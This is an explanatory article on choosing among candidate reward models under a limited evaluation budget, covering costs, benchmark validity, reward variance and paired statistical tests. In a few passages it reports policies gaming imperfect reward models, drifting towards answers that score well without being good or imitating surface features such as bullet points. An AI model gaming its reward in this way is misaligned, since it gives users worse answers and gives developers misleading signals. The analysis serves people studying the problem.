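# Choosing among candidate reward models under a limited evaluation budget

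## Reward models, candidate pools and what an evaluation costs

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, higher for better answers. Developers of language models use it when they want human judgement but asking a person every time is impractical. They use it mainly in training, where the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of a chatbot system in production, describes reward models, built on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, that guide training and help developers choose between trained versions.

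A developer usually has more than one reward model that could be used in the training run. There may be ten or a hundred of these candidates. Testing a candidate costs money and gives noisy results, so the developer has to decide which ones to test, how often, and when to stop. Choosing a bad reward model affects every language model trained with it.

### Training from preference pairs

The raw material is a set of comparisons. A paid annotator, a user or another language model looks at two answers to the same prompt and marks one as "chosen" and the other as "rejected". The standard training method, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in textbook form, turns these marks into scores by way of a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

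P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, a) − r(x, b))))

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected), averaged over the training pairs

Here x is the prompt, a and b are the two answers, and r is the score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training lowers the loss by pushing the chosen answer's score up relative to the rejected one's. The push on each pair is proportional to one minus the probability in the first line, so it is large for a pair the model ranks wrongly and almost zero for a pair it already ranks correctly by a wide margin. "Chosen" means only better than the other answer. Both answers may be wrong, as Lambert notes, and the model can still learn from the pair.

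To build the network, developers usually take a pretrained language model (the base model) and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. Sizes range from about 350 million to 70 billion parameters, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026). Scoring a text takes little compute because it requires only one forward pass (one run of the text through the network), and this matters for the evaluation budget.

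The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so adding ten to every score changes nothing, and a 4 from one reward model need not mean the same as a 4 from another. Evaluators therefore mostly count correct rankings. An item is one test case, usually a prompt with a better and a worse answer. A candidate gets the item right if it gives the better answer the higher score. The share of items it gets right is its measured score. The developer wants to know its true score, which is the average it would reach on unlimited items from the same source.

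### Two uses

The simpler use is best-of-N sampling. The language model generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user sees the highest-scoring answer. This leaves the language model unchanged but takes N times as much computation to generate answers. Developers also run the procedure offline and keep the highest-scoring answers as training data.

The other use is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which took its present form in 2017. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide it into three steps. Developers collect human feedback on the outputs of a language model, fit a reward model to the feedback, and then optimise the language model (the "policy", in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning) against the reward model. In a common version of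 the last step the policy writes an answer y to each prompt x, and the algorithm adjusts the policy so as to raise the average of

r(x, y) − β × (divergence of the policy from its starting point)

The divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities that the policy assigns to its answers have shifted, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is needed because a reward model only approximates human judgement, and a policy trained hard enough against it will drift towards answers that score well without being good. Part of the problem comes from the labels, which record approval. As Casper and colleagues point out, an answer that sounds confident can win approval even when it is wrong.

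Downstream performance is the quality of the final result, whether that is the selected answers or the trained language model. It is what the developer cares about, but it also takes the most resources to measure.

### Where the candidates come from

A pool of candidates grows quickly. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report training about 120 reward models of roughly 8 billion parameters in *RewardBench 2*, a paper that introduces a test set for reward models. They used several base models and trained on one set of 270,000 preference pairs, another of 80,000, or both. They also tried three learning rates (the size of the training steps) and one, two or three epochs (passes through the data).

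With one base model and one data collection, the average benchmark score ranged from 49.8 to 63.5 depending on the learning rate and the number of epochs. Random seeds, which fix things like the order of the training data, multiply the number of candidates further. Checkpoints, the intermediate states that a developer saves during a training run, do the same, since any of them can serve as a reward model.

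Many candidate reward models come from outside the developer's own team. Fresh human preference data are awkward to buy. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly batches, puts the price of a smaller contract at about $500,000, and expects buyers to discard much of the early data. New teams often do without such data and instead use feedback from AI models or download a finished reward model. Developers can treat a downloaded model as a candidate just like one they trained themselves, but they know less about its training data.

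A general-purpose language model can also serve as a reward model if instructed to pick the better of two answers or to rate each on a scale. Practitioners call this a language model as judge. Its judgments can change with the wording of the instruction, so the same model with two different prompts counts as two candidates. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, ran the same judges under two prompts, and GPT-4o mini agreed with human preferences on 66.5% of pairs under one and 62.8% under the other.

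### A ladder of evaluations

A reward model can be tested in several ways, and the more expensive tests tend to measure something closer to downstream performance.

| Evaluation | Order of cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Stored benchmark items | 8 minutes for a candidate of 8 billion parameters, 30 minutes for one of 70 billion | Malik and colleagues |
| Fresh labels from a language model | under $0.01 per label | Lambert |
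| Fresh labels from people | about $1 to over $10 per label | Lambert |
| Best-of-N on stored answers | 16 answers to score per prompt, for each candidate | Malik and colleagues |
| Full training run with reinforcement learning | 2 days on 16 GPUs for each candidate | Malik and colleagues |
| Human votes on the trained language models | about 2,000 votes per model | Frick and colleagues |

The least demanding evaluation is to run a candidate reward model on an existing benchmark, which takes very little compute. Frick and colleagues released 16,038 pairs of answers with the votes of 6,120 people, collected on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models. Anyone can test a new candidate on these pairs. Evaluating about 160 models on RewardBench 2 took about 30 GPU-hours in total, less than half the 64 GPU-hours it takes to train a single 8-billion-parameter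 reward model for one epoch.

Stored items, however, may leak into the training data of later candidates, and they may not resemble the prompts that a particular developer's users write. Fresh labels address both problems but cost money. A language model's labels are at least a hundred times cheaper than a person's, but they contain that model's errors, and a candidate that shares those errors will look better than it is. Casper and colleagues observe that human annotators are often paid by the example, which gives them a reason to cut corners, and that long conversations use up a labelling budget faster than short ones.

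In a best-of-N test, a reward model has to find a good answer among many instead of ranking two. Malik and colleagues had one language model write 16 answers to each prompt, and each of 113 reward models then selected the one it scored highest. Frick and colleagues stored 32 answers for each of 2,555 prompts, all from tasks where a program can check whether an answer is correct. In both cases, most of the work is writing and grading the answers, which only has to be done once. Testing another reward model then only requires running it to score those answers.

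The full training run takes two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours, about 25 times as much as all the benchmark evaluations just mentioned combined. Malik and colleagues made 17 such runs, although they had trained 120-odd candidates. Frick and colleagues call the full test "prohibitively expensive" and limited theirs to nine reward models. They used each one to label training data for a separate copy of the same language model, trained the copies on those labels, and put them on Chatbot Arena with three unaltered models for comparison. Over six days, volunteers cast 12,190 votes. At the prices Lambert gives for human labels, buying those votes would have cost from about $12,000 to more than $120,000, in addition to the cost of training.

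The most expensive evaluation comes closest to measuring what the developer wants to know, but it is still noisy, and the budget covers only a few such evaluations. Four of the nine trained models finished within four points of each other on the site's rating scale, and the 95% confidence interval around each rating extended about nine or ten points to either side.

A developer choosing between base models also has to train a reward model from each one before evaluating it. Malik and colleagues used 1,280 GPU-hours to train one from a base model with 70 billion parameters.

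### Shared costs and separate costs

The ladder does not show whether the developer learns about all the candidates or only one from a unit of spending, a distinction that affects almost every later choice.

Suppose first that nearly all the cost is in labeling. The developer pays people to say which of two answers is better, and every candidate then scores the same pair for next to nothing. A thousand labels at $5 each cost $5,000 whether the pool holds two candidates or a hundred. Dropping a weak candidate early saves a few minutes of computing but no labels. The budget limits how many items can be labeled, and the developer can choose only which items to label and when to stop. It also helps that all candidates face the same items, because an unusually hard batch then lowers all their scores together. The comparison between two candidates depends on the items that one gets right and the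 other gets wrong, and the share of such items is their discordance rate.

The situation is different when each candidate needs its own test, because effort can then be moved from hopeless candidates to promising ones. This applies to judges that write out a long chain of reasoning before each verdict, since that computation has to be repeated for every candidate and every item. It also applies to training runs and to human rating of the outputs of trained models. Frick and colleagues sampled their pairs of models evenly, with about 190 votes for each pair, which suited their aim of seeing how well benchmark scores predict the whole ranking. A developer who only wanted the best of the nine models could have stopped collecting votes for those that had plainly fallen behind as the votes came in, and given the rest to the leaders.

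The two cost structures can occur together. If a developer tests long-reasoning judges on freshly labelled items, the labels are a shared cost and each judge's running time is a separate one, and which is larger depends on the prices. Labels are usually the larger cost when ordinary reward models are tested on human labels, while the runs almost certainly are when testing requires full training runs.

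### A running example

Each procedure can be tried on the same invented example, in which a developer has ten candidates, A to J. A candidate's true score is the share of pairs it ranks correctly. The scores fall in one-point steps from 76% for A to 67% for J, and any two candidates have a discordance rate of 15%.

For A and B, this means that on average, of every 100 items, A alone is right on 8 and B alone is right on 7, while on the other 85 they are either both right or both wrong. The only reason to prefer A is that one-item difference. For A and J the figures are 12 and 3, a difference that is much easier to detect.

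For the developer, a gain of less than 2 points is not worth the money it would take to find. This smallest difference worth detecting is called the indifference zone, written δ, so here δ = 2 points. A is the best candidate, but B and C, at 75% and 74%, are within δ of it, so the developer loses nothing important by choosing either. Choosing D or any candidate below it is a mistake.

The developer cannot see these true scores and must rely on measured ones. The example is not especially hard, since real candidates can be closer together. In the human-preference test of Frick and colleagues, the ten highest-scoring reward models and judges all fell between 65.3% and 68.6%, a range of 3.3 points, compared with 9 points for A to J.

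Before testing starts, the developer has to choose which score to collect, since accuracy on stored pairs is only a proxy for downstream performance. The developer then needs to estimate how far a measured score is likely to be from the true one, and how many items it takes to tell A from C. The choice of procedure comes after that, and the developer must specify whether it should name a single winner or keep a shortlist, and how often it may be wrong. If candidates need separate tests, the developer also has to consider whether it is worth using each batch of results to decide which to test next. The budget must be divided between cheap tests and training runs, and the developer has to choose the base models for those runs. Once one candidate has come out on top, the developer needs to estimate how much of its measured score is luck and correct the score accordingly.

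## Which score to select on

A selection procedure can guarantee only that it finds a candidate with a high true score on the items the developer chose. If it picks A with 95% confidence, that confidence applies to the share of pairs A ranks correctly. It extends to downstream performance only as far as ranking accuracy predicts that performance, which depends on how the developer will use the reward model. Accuracy on a good benchmark is a fair guide for best-of-N sampling. For reinforcement learning, it rules out bad candidates but has been a poor guide to choosing among good ones.

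### Best-of-N sampling

RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues' test set, has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of them, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, and a candidate passes only if it scores the right answer above all three. Random guessing therefore gets 25%, compared with 50% on ordinary pairs. The five domains are factuality (475 prompts), precise instruction following such as "Answer without the letter u" (160), mathematics (183), safety (450) and focus, which tests whether an answer stays on the question (495).

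The sixth domain, ties, has 102 prompts with several right answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. A candidate does well if it ranks every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the spread among the right ones. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so the 102 ties prompts together count as much as the 495 focus prompts.

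About 70% of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots and had not been public before. This matters for prediction because if a benchmark reuses prompts from the tests later used to evaluate the trained language model, the overlap will account for some of the agreement between their scores.

Malik and colleagues compared the benchmark scores of 113 reward models with their best-of-16 results on seven tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The linear correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87. Of the benchmark's domains, factuality was the best predictor.

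Two features of the experiment inflate the number. The 113 reward models ranged from very poor to very good, and a relation that is clear over such a range can be much weaker among ten similar candidates. The answers also came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak language model. The team chose it because stronger models got most of their 16 answers right, so a reward model's choice among them made little difference.

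### Reinforcement learning

The same team then used 17 of its reward models for training with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Every run started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. The team graded each trained policy by its average score on nine standard tasks. The starting model scored 54.1. A version trained on the same preference data with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a simpler method that uses preference pairs without reinforcement learning, scored 60.3.

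| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's own lineage, listed as strong | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Policy's own lineage, trained on reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Policy's own lineage, trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

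Among the nine strong models, benchmark scores differ by almost 19 points and the trained policies by 1.2. The best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.5 on the benchmark, and the correlation between benchmark score and policy performance within this group is −0.26. Over all 17 models the correlation is +0.72, but without the three that learned from reversed preferences it is −0.72. The same experiment can thus yield a strong correlation of either sign, depending on which candidates are included.

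Malik and colleagues read the results cautiously, as showing that PPO results level off once a reward model is decent. The results don't establish that higher accuracy does harm, because each policy's grade is that of the best checkpoint over several training settings, and differences of a few tenths of a point could easily be chance. Changing the benchmark would not have helped, because they also scored the 17 models on four others, including the human-preference pairs of Frick and colleagues, and the scores on all five correlated at 0.89 or more.

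### Reward models from another lineage

The third row of the table is the strongest evidence against selecting by benchmark score. The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores of the 17 and were the best at choosing among 16 answers, but in PPO they did worse than every strong model from the policy's own lineage. The top scorer, at 72.6 on the benchmark, left the policy at 54.5 after PPO, close to where it started.

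A model's lineage is the series of training stages that produced it. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT are closely related, since both descend from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in later training. Mismatched prompts had a smaller effect than mismatched lineage. Two reward models had the right lineage but were trained only on the Skywork preference data, whose prompts differ from those in the PPO runs, and their policies reached 57.0 and 58.5. Malik and colleagues repeated the mismatched runs with a weaker penalty on divergence (β = 0.0325 instead of 0.05), and the gap remained.

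They did not isolate the cause, but they found, on 977 prompts answered by eight language models, that reward models give slightly higher scores to text written by their own base model. Inaccurate scoring of the policy's text is unlikely to be the full explanation, though, because the 16 answers in the best-of-N test came from the same model that PPO then trained, and the Llama-based reward models chose well among them. The problem must arise during training. The policy's answers may change until the reward model scores them badly, or the reward model may rank the answers well but space its scores in a way that gives the policy little to learn from.

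The evidence is also thin, since it covers only three reward models, all from one lineage other than the policy's, and a single starting policy. Still, the drop is large enough to justify the team's advice, which is to train a base model from the policy's own lineage with the data and training settings of a high-scoring reward model. This requires another training run instead of relying on a downloaded checkpoint.

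### Two studies from 2024

Doubts about accuracy benchmarks are older than RewardBench 2. For the experiment with nine reward models and 12,190 votes, Frick and colleagues picked popular models that scored high on the original RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with one better and one worse answer. To label the training data, each reward model scored 16 answers by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. The answer it scored highest became the "chosen" one, and one drawn at random from its ranking became the "rejected" one. Frick and colleagues then used these pairs for training with DPO.

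The nine trained copies ended with Chatbot Arena ratings between 1172 and 1216, compared with 1178 for the unaltered model. Four finished slightly below the unaltered model, including the one trained with the largest reward model, the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4. Copies trained with reward models that scored higher on RewardBench tended to have lower ratings. All nine reward models had been chosen for doing well on RewardBench, so their scores differed little, which limited how well the scores could predict the ratings. A developer choosing among top-scoring reward models faces the same limitation.

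The study also suggests that decent reward models are not all interchangeable. The best copy was rated 44 points above the worst, which means it would win about 56% of votes against it. The intervals of nine or ten points are too small to explain that gap. Human voters may notice differences that an average over standard tasks hides, or DPO may respond to the reward model differently from PPO.

Frick and colleagues then compared how well different measures predicted the ratings. Plain accuracy on pairs labelled by people did best, and their benchmark as a whole reached a correlation of 0.77. A candidate's score in its weakest categories predicted the ratings better than its average score, with a peak correlation of 0.80, presumably because the language model can exploit any domain in which its reward model is weak. These correlations are probably too high, because the team tried 12 measures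 in 12 domains against only nine outcomes, and some of those combinations will fit nine points well by luck.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used artificial preferences to avoid the cost of human votes. They trained ten reward models from the same base, each on data in which they had reversed a different share of the labels. Each model in turn served as the true human preference and the other nine as imperfect copies of it, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured how often the copy agreed with the "truth" and what fraction of the possible improvement a policy trained on the copy achieved.

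Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models, was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Candidates with nearly the same accuracy could still lead to quite different policies. These candidates differed only in label noise and shared a base model with one another and with the policy, so accuracy was probably a better predictor here than it would be in a real pool, where base models and training data also vary.

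### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, gave a mathematical account of how an accurate reward model can fail in training. Accuracy depends on the order in which a reward model puts the answers. Training also depends on how far apart it puts them. For a prompt x and a policy that writes answers y, they define

reward variance = average of (r(x, y) − average score)² over the policy's answers

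which equals half the average squared gap between two answers drawn independently from the policy. Multiplying every score by ten would multiply the variance by a hundred, so one has to bring the candidates to a common scale before comparing them.

Suppose a policy writes four answers to a prompt, each a quarter of the time. One candidate scores them 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, in the right order. Another scores them −0.6, 0.2, −0.2 and 0.6, which swaps the middle two. Both use a scale from −1 to 1, but the first gives its extreme scores to answers this policy almost never writes. The first ranks all six pairs correctly and has a reward variance of 0.000125. The second ranks five of the six correctly and has a variance of 0.2, 1,600 times as large.

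In the simplest kind of policy, where every answer has one adjustable number of its own, and with the divergence penalty left out, a training step changes that number in proportion to

(probability of the answer) × (its score − the policy's average score)

For the best of the four answers, this is 0.25 × 0.015 = 0.00375 under the first candidate and 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 under the second. The first candidate, though perfectly accurate, pushes the policy towards the best answer one fortieth as hard as the second does. An answer that the policy never writes gets no push, however highly the reward model scores it.

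The first theorem of Razin and colleagues extends this to language models in general. The training time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the reward variance averaged over the training prompts. This holds whether the expected reward is measured with the true reward or with the reward model. In the example, the lower bound is about 12 times as high for the accurate candidate. The proof also shows that when the variance is low, the higher derivatives of the training objective are small too, so the slope starts small and cannot steepen quickly.

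Two more theorems, proved for the simple kind of policy, follow from the first. One is that for any starting policy there is a perfectly accurate reward model under which the true reward rises arbitrarily slowly, and an almost wholly inaccurate one under which it rises fast. The inaccurate model ranks nearly every pair wrong but gives one good answer a far higher score than all the others. The other theorem is that the best reward model depends on the policy. For example, two reward models might each give a high score to a different good answer and the same low score to everything else. A policy that sometimes writes the first answer and almost never the second will learn quickly from the first reward model and hardly at all from the second. The order is reversed for a policy that sometimes writes the second answer and almost never the first, so any ranking of reward models that ignores the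 policy will be wrong for at least one of these policies.

The experiments support this on a small scale. The team trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with each of five ordinary reward models, and with a sixth built to rank perfectly but space its scores narrowly. A high-quality public reward model stood in for human judgement and supplied the true reward. Training with the sixth model raised the true reward much more slowly than training with the less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes through the data, one of the ordinary models even raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did, which also had fairly low variance.

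After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. As Razin and colleagues point out, the negative correlation is weak evidence about ordinary pools, because there were only six reward models and one was built to break the link with accuracy.

Variance cannot replace accuracy as the selection score either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest variance for every policy. It produced the largest gains in its own score but not in true reward. The ranking of the other three changed with the policy.

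The theory fits the contrast in the RewardBench 2 results. Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal there. It is unclear whether low variance also explains the lineage effect, because Malik and colleagues did not report variance for their 17 models.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) examines individual scoring mistakes rather than the spacing of scores. A wrong score does little damage if the policy rarely writes that answer, or if the score is below the policy's starting average, because training won't favour that answer. Some mistakes help. When a policy writes a mediocre answer more often than the best one, correct scores can draw it to the mediocre answer and keep it there for a long time. A reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre answer low helps the policy avoid this. Ordinary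 accuracy counts all these errors equally. Shang and colleagues found that versions of accuracy that weight errors by their likely harm usually predicted the trained model's performance better, across several datasets and the Llama, OLMo and Qwen model families, but the correlation could still be weak.

### Benchmarks that test more than the verdict

Some candidates, called generative reward models, write out their reasons before they name the better answer, so an evaluator can check the reasons as well as the choice. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) used two such models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy in separate runs. The two models' accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's performance improved with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

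The models' stated reasons differed much more than their verdicts. For every item, the team had Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, write a reference explanation and then judge whether the reward model's reasons matched it. In one example, the reward model correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to a cold one, but its stated reason is the reply's bullet points, which a policy can learn to produce much more easily than sympathy. On HelpSteer3, a human-labeled dataset, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with reasons that failed the check, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

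On that set, accuracy had a correlation of 0.366 with the average performance of the trained policies. The correlation was 0.947 when a verdict counted only if the reasons also passed. Both figures come from seven reward models, and most of the difference between them is due to one, RRM-32B. Without it, the published scores give correlations of about 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for the stricter measure. Checking the reasons is probably worthwhile, since it picked out the one candidate that ruined its policy, but it has not been shown to be nearly three times as informative as accuracy alone. It also requires a strong language model to review every candidate's explanations, and it can't be used on ordinary reward models, which output a number and no reasons.

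Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, changed the items instead. Each of their 2,830 pairs has two answers of good general quality, one that meets a particular user's stated wishes and one that disregards them. The best model they tested got at most 75.94% right in any of the three subject areas. They also used six ordinary reward models for best-of-16 sampling and for PPO with a policy of only 0.5 billion parameters, and compared the rankings.

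Spearman's correlation was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO, both higher than for two rival sets of personal preferences. These results do not justify Ma and colleagues' conclusion that their benchmark is a faithful predictor, because with six models about one random ordering in four would reach 0.37. The narrow confidence intervals they report for each model's accuracy do not reduce this uncertainty, which comes from having only six models to rank. The least accurate of the six, a model of 1.8 billion parameters, produced the second-best results in both tests.

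### The case for accuracy benchmarks

Accuracy still matters despite these results. Malik and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient for good training, and their own failures support both claims. The three reward models that learned from reversed preferences scored 41.4, 22.1 and 6.1 on RewardBench 2, and their policies scored 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0, respectively. A benchmark run that takes minutes would have saved a developer two days on 16 GPUs for each model.

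Accuracy also matters more as training goes on. Razin and colleagues found that policies trained with accurate reward models usually reached a given level of true reward with less divergence from the starting policy, while inaccurate reward models were more likely to push the policy toward answers that score well but are worse. Their argument against accuracy is about how quickly the policy improves in the first few passes through the data.

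The benchmark is therefore most useful for ruling out reward models that score below a threshold, which depends on the set-up. In the PPO experiment, the threshold was somewhere between 41 and 50 points. Above it, a developer who plans to use reinforcement learning has little reason to spend money on the last two points of general benchmark accuracy. Those points are more likely to be worth the money for best-of-N sampling.

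### Choosing the items

If the general benchmark only decides which candidates to consider, the score for the final choice has to come from items closer to the intended use. The evidence is strongest for prompts. Wen and colleagues rewrote a growing share of the test prompts and found that accuracy predicted PPO results less and less well, while best-of-N results were little affected by paraphrasing alone. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an account of how a team trained an open language model, reports that the reward model struggled in training to judge answers to HelpSteer3's broad and complex instructions consistently. Yet of the prompt sets considered, HelpSteer3 had the widest average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers, which suggested it would be easy to judge. That gap was measured on stored answers, whereas in training the reward model has to score what the policy writes.

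Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on stored answers but low accuracy on the policy's own answers tended to train policies poorly, which supports testing on the policy's own answers too. The experiments of Wen and colleagues only partly support this. When they replaced the stored answers with answers from the policy, the correlation with PPO results rose from 0.61 to 0.65, which is within the margin of error, and the correlation with best-of-N results fell from 0.75 to 0.64. The quality of the answers mattered more than their source. The most informative items paired a very good answer with a middling one for PPO, and a middling answer with a poor one for best-of-N.

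A reasonable procedure for reinforcement learning is to draw prompts from the planned training set, have the starting policy write several answers to each, and buy labels for pairs that include some of its best answers. The same answers and labels can be used for every candidate. Reward variance takes little extra work to compute, because it needs the scores but no labels. Nobody has established how to weigh it against accuracy, so it seems safest to use it as a warning, and to drop or retrain a candidate that hardly separates the policy's answers. The developer with candidates A to J would build the items this way, so that the 2-point difference δ is measured on prompts and answers like those the chosen reward model will score.

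Safety items should stay out of the average. In one of the base-model comparisons by Malik and colleagues, the reward model with the highest RewardBench 2 average (73.3) had the lowest safety score of the seven (79.8). The runner-up averaged 72.8 and scored 89.6 on safety. Selecting on the average would have sacrificed almost ten points of safety for half a point overall. A developer can prevent this by setting a minimum safety score in advance and choosing only among the candidates that reach it. The items used to measure that score should follow the developer's own rules on what to refuse, since the safety part of RewardBench 2 deliberately leaves out several kinds of request on which developers disagree.

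## How noisy a reward model's score is

Suppose the developer tests candidate A, whose true score is 76%, on 1,000 fresh items. The measured score could easily come out at 74% or 78%, because some sets of 1,000 items suit A better than others. Testing more items shrinks this error but does little to reduce several other kinds of error.

| Source of noise | Do more items reduce it? | What else helps |
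|---|---|---|
| Draw of items | Yes | Giving every candidate the same items |
| Random label errors | Yes, at a higher price | Several labels per item |
| Systematic label errors | No | Reviewing labels that strong models reject |
| A judge's random variation between runs | Yes | Averaging repeated verdicts |
| Choice of the judge that supplies the labels | No | Using several judges |
| Items that share a prompt | Only if they bring new prompts | Fewer items per prompt |
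| Software differences | Partly | Identical settings for all candidates |
| Training seeds | No | Training each recipe more than once |

### The standard error of one score

An item counts as 1 if the candidate ranks it correctly and 0 if not. For a candidate with true score p, the variance of one item is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Averaging n independent items divides the variance by n, so

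standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the true score. For A on 1,000 items, it is √(0.76 × 0.24 / 1,000), or 1.35 percentage points. About 95% of measured scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true score, or between 73.4% and 78.6% for A. Halving that range takes four times as many items. The developer doesn't know the true score, p, so they use the measured score instead.

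### Comparing two candidates on the same items

The developer mostly wants to know the difference between two candidates. If A and C (true score 74%) were each tested on a separate set of 1,000 items, their per-item variances would add to 0.1824 + 0.1924, or about 0.375, and the difference would have a standard error of 1.94 points, almost as large as the 2-point gap between them.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends giving both candidates the same items and analysing the difference item by item. For each item, write +1 if only A is right, −1 if only C is right and 0 if they are both right or both wrong. With a discordance rate of 15% and a gap of 2 points, these values occur on 8.5%, 6.5% and 85% of items. The average is the gap, written Δ. The square is 1 on every discordant item and 0 elsewhere, so its average is the discordance rate d. Since a variance is the average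 square minus the squared average,

variance per item = d − Δ²

standard error of the difference = √((d − Δ²) / n)

For A and C the variance is 0.15 − 0.0004, or about 0.15 instead of 0.375. The standard error on 1,000 items falls to 1.22 points, and the chance that C outscores A falls from about 15% to about 5%. Matching this precision with separate sets would take 2,500 items per candidate. A shared set needs fewer because items that are easy or hard for both candidates cancel out of the difference.

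Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the paired variance of more than 100,000 pairs of language models. On many tests it was close to the variance of a single model's score, p(1 − p). By that rule, the paired variance for A and C would be about 0.18, so the running example is slightly optimistic. A lower figure is plausible for reward models, though, because an ordinary reward model gives the same answer the same score each time, while many of Wang's models generated a new answer to each question, which added randomness.

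The matching significance test is McNemar's test, which uses only the discordant items. If b is the number that only A gets right and c the number that only C gets right, the test statistic is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

If the candidates were equally good, each discordant item would be equally likely to favor either one, and z would exceed 1.96 in either direction about 5% of the time. On 1,000 items, the expected counts are 85 and 65, which gives z = 1.63. The expected z reaches 1.96 at about 1,440 items, but the test would still fail to detect the gap about half the time. For A and J, the expected counts are 12 and 3 per hundred items, so 100 items give z = 2.3.

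With more than two candidates, the developer can run the paired calculation for each pair or fit a single statistical model to all the results. Mandujano Reyes (2026) fits a single model in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, treating each item's difficulty as a random effect common to all candidates. For two candidates, this method gives the same answer as Miller's formulas.

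### Labelling only the disagreements

When A and C prefer the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the item doesn't affect the difference in their accuracy, whatever its label. The developer can therefore run both candidates on unlabelled pairs first and buy labels only where they disagree. Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad described this method in 2023 and called it discordant pair analysis.

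Comparing A and C on 1,000 items then requires about 150 labels instead of 1,000. At $5 a label, the cost falls from $5,000 to $750 with no loss of precision. The developer can instead spend the full $5,000 labeling the disagreements among about 6,700 items, which lowers the standard error of the difference from 1.22 points to 0.47.

The saving is smaller with more candidates, because an item needs a label if any two of them disagree. When three candidates split on an item, they divide two against one, so exactly two of the three pairs disagree. If each pair disagrees on 15% of items, the three candidates split on 3 × 15% / 2, or 22.5%, of items.

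For all ten candidates, the discordance rate only sets limits on the share of items that need a label. If one candidate disagrees with the other nine, 9 of the 45 pairs disagree, and an even split gives 25. The average over all items must be 15% of 45, or 6.75, so the share is between 6.75/25 and 6.75/9, or 27% and 75%. If the chance of a correct ranking varies from item to item along a beta distribution (a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1), the share is about 40%. Running the candidates gives the exact share before the developer pays for any labels. The share also falls as weak candidates drop out.

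The method has some limits:

- It measures differences only. To learn whether A's true score is 76% or 66%, or whether a candidate meets a minimum safety score, the developer also has to label a random sample of the items on which the candidates agree.
- It works for accuracy because accuracy is a plain average. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (2026) concerns the F1 score, a ratio that combines missed cases and false alarms. Items on which both models agree still enter the top and bottom of that ratio, so their labels can change which model ranks higher.
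- On items with four answers, as in most of RewardBench 2, two candidates can choose different wrong answers. Such items need a label even though they turn out not to be discordant.

Human labellers are also likely to disagree most on the disputed items, so some of the savings are probably best spent on second and third labels for them.

### Wrong and disputed labels

Suppose each label is wrong with probability e, regardless of which candidate it favours. A candidate with true score p then scores e + (1 − 2e)p on average. The constant e cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so

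measured gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap

The discordance rate stays the same, because whether two candidates disagree doesn't depend on the label. With 10% of labels wrong, the 2-point gap between A and C shrinks to 1.6 points, and the developer needs about 1.6 times as many items to detect it. With 20% wrong, the gap shrinks to 1.2 points and the developer needs 2.8 times as many. Random errors don't change the order of the candidates.

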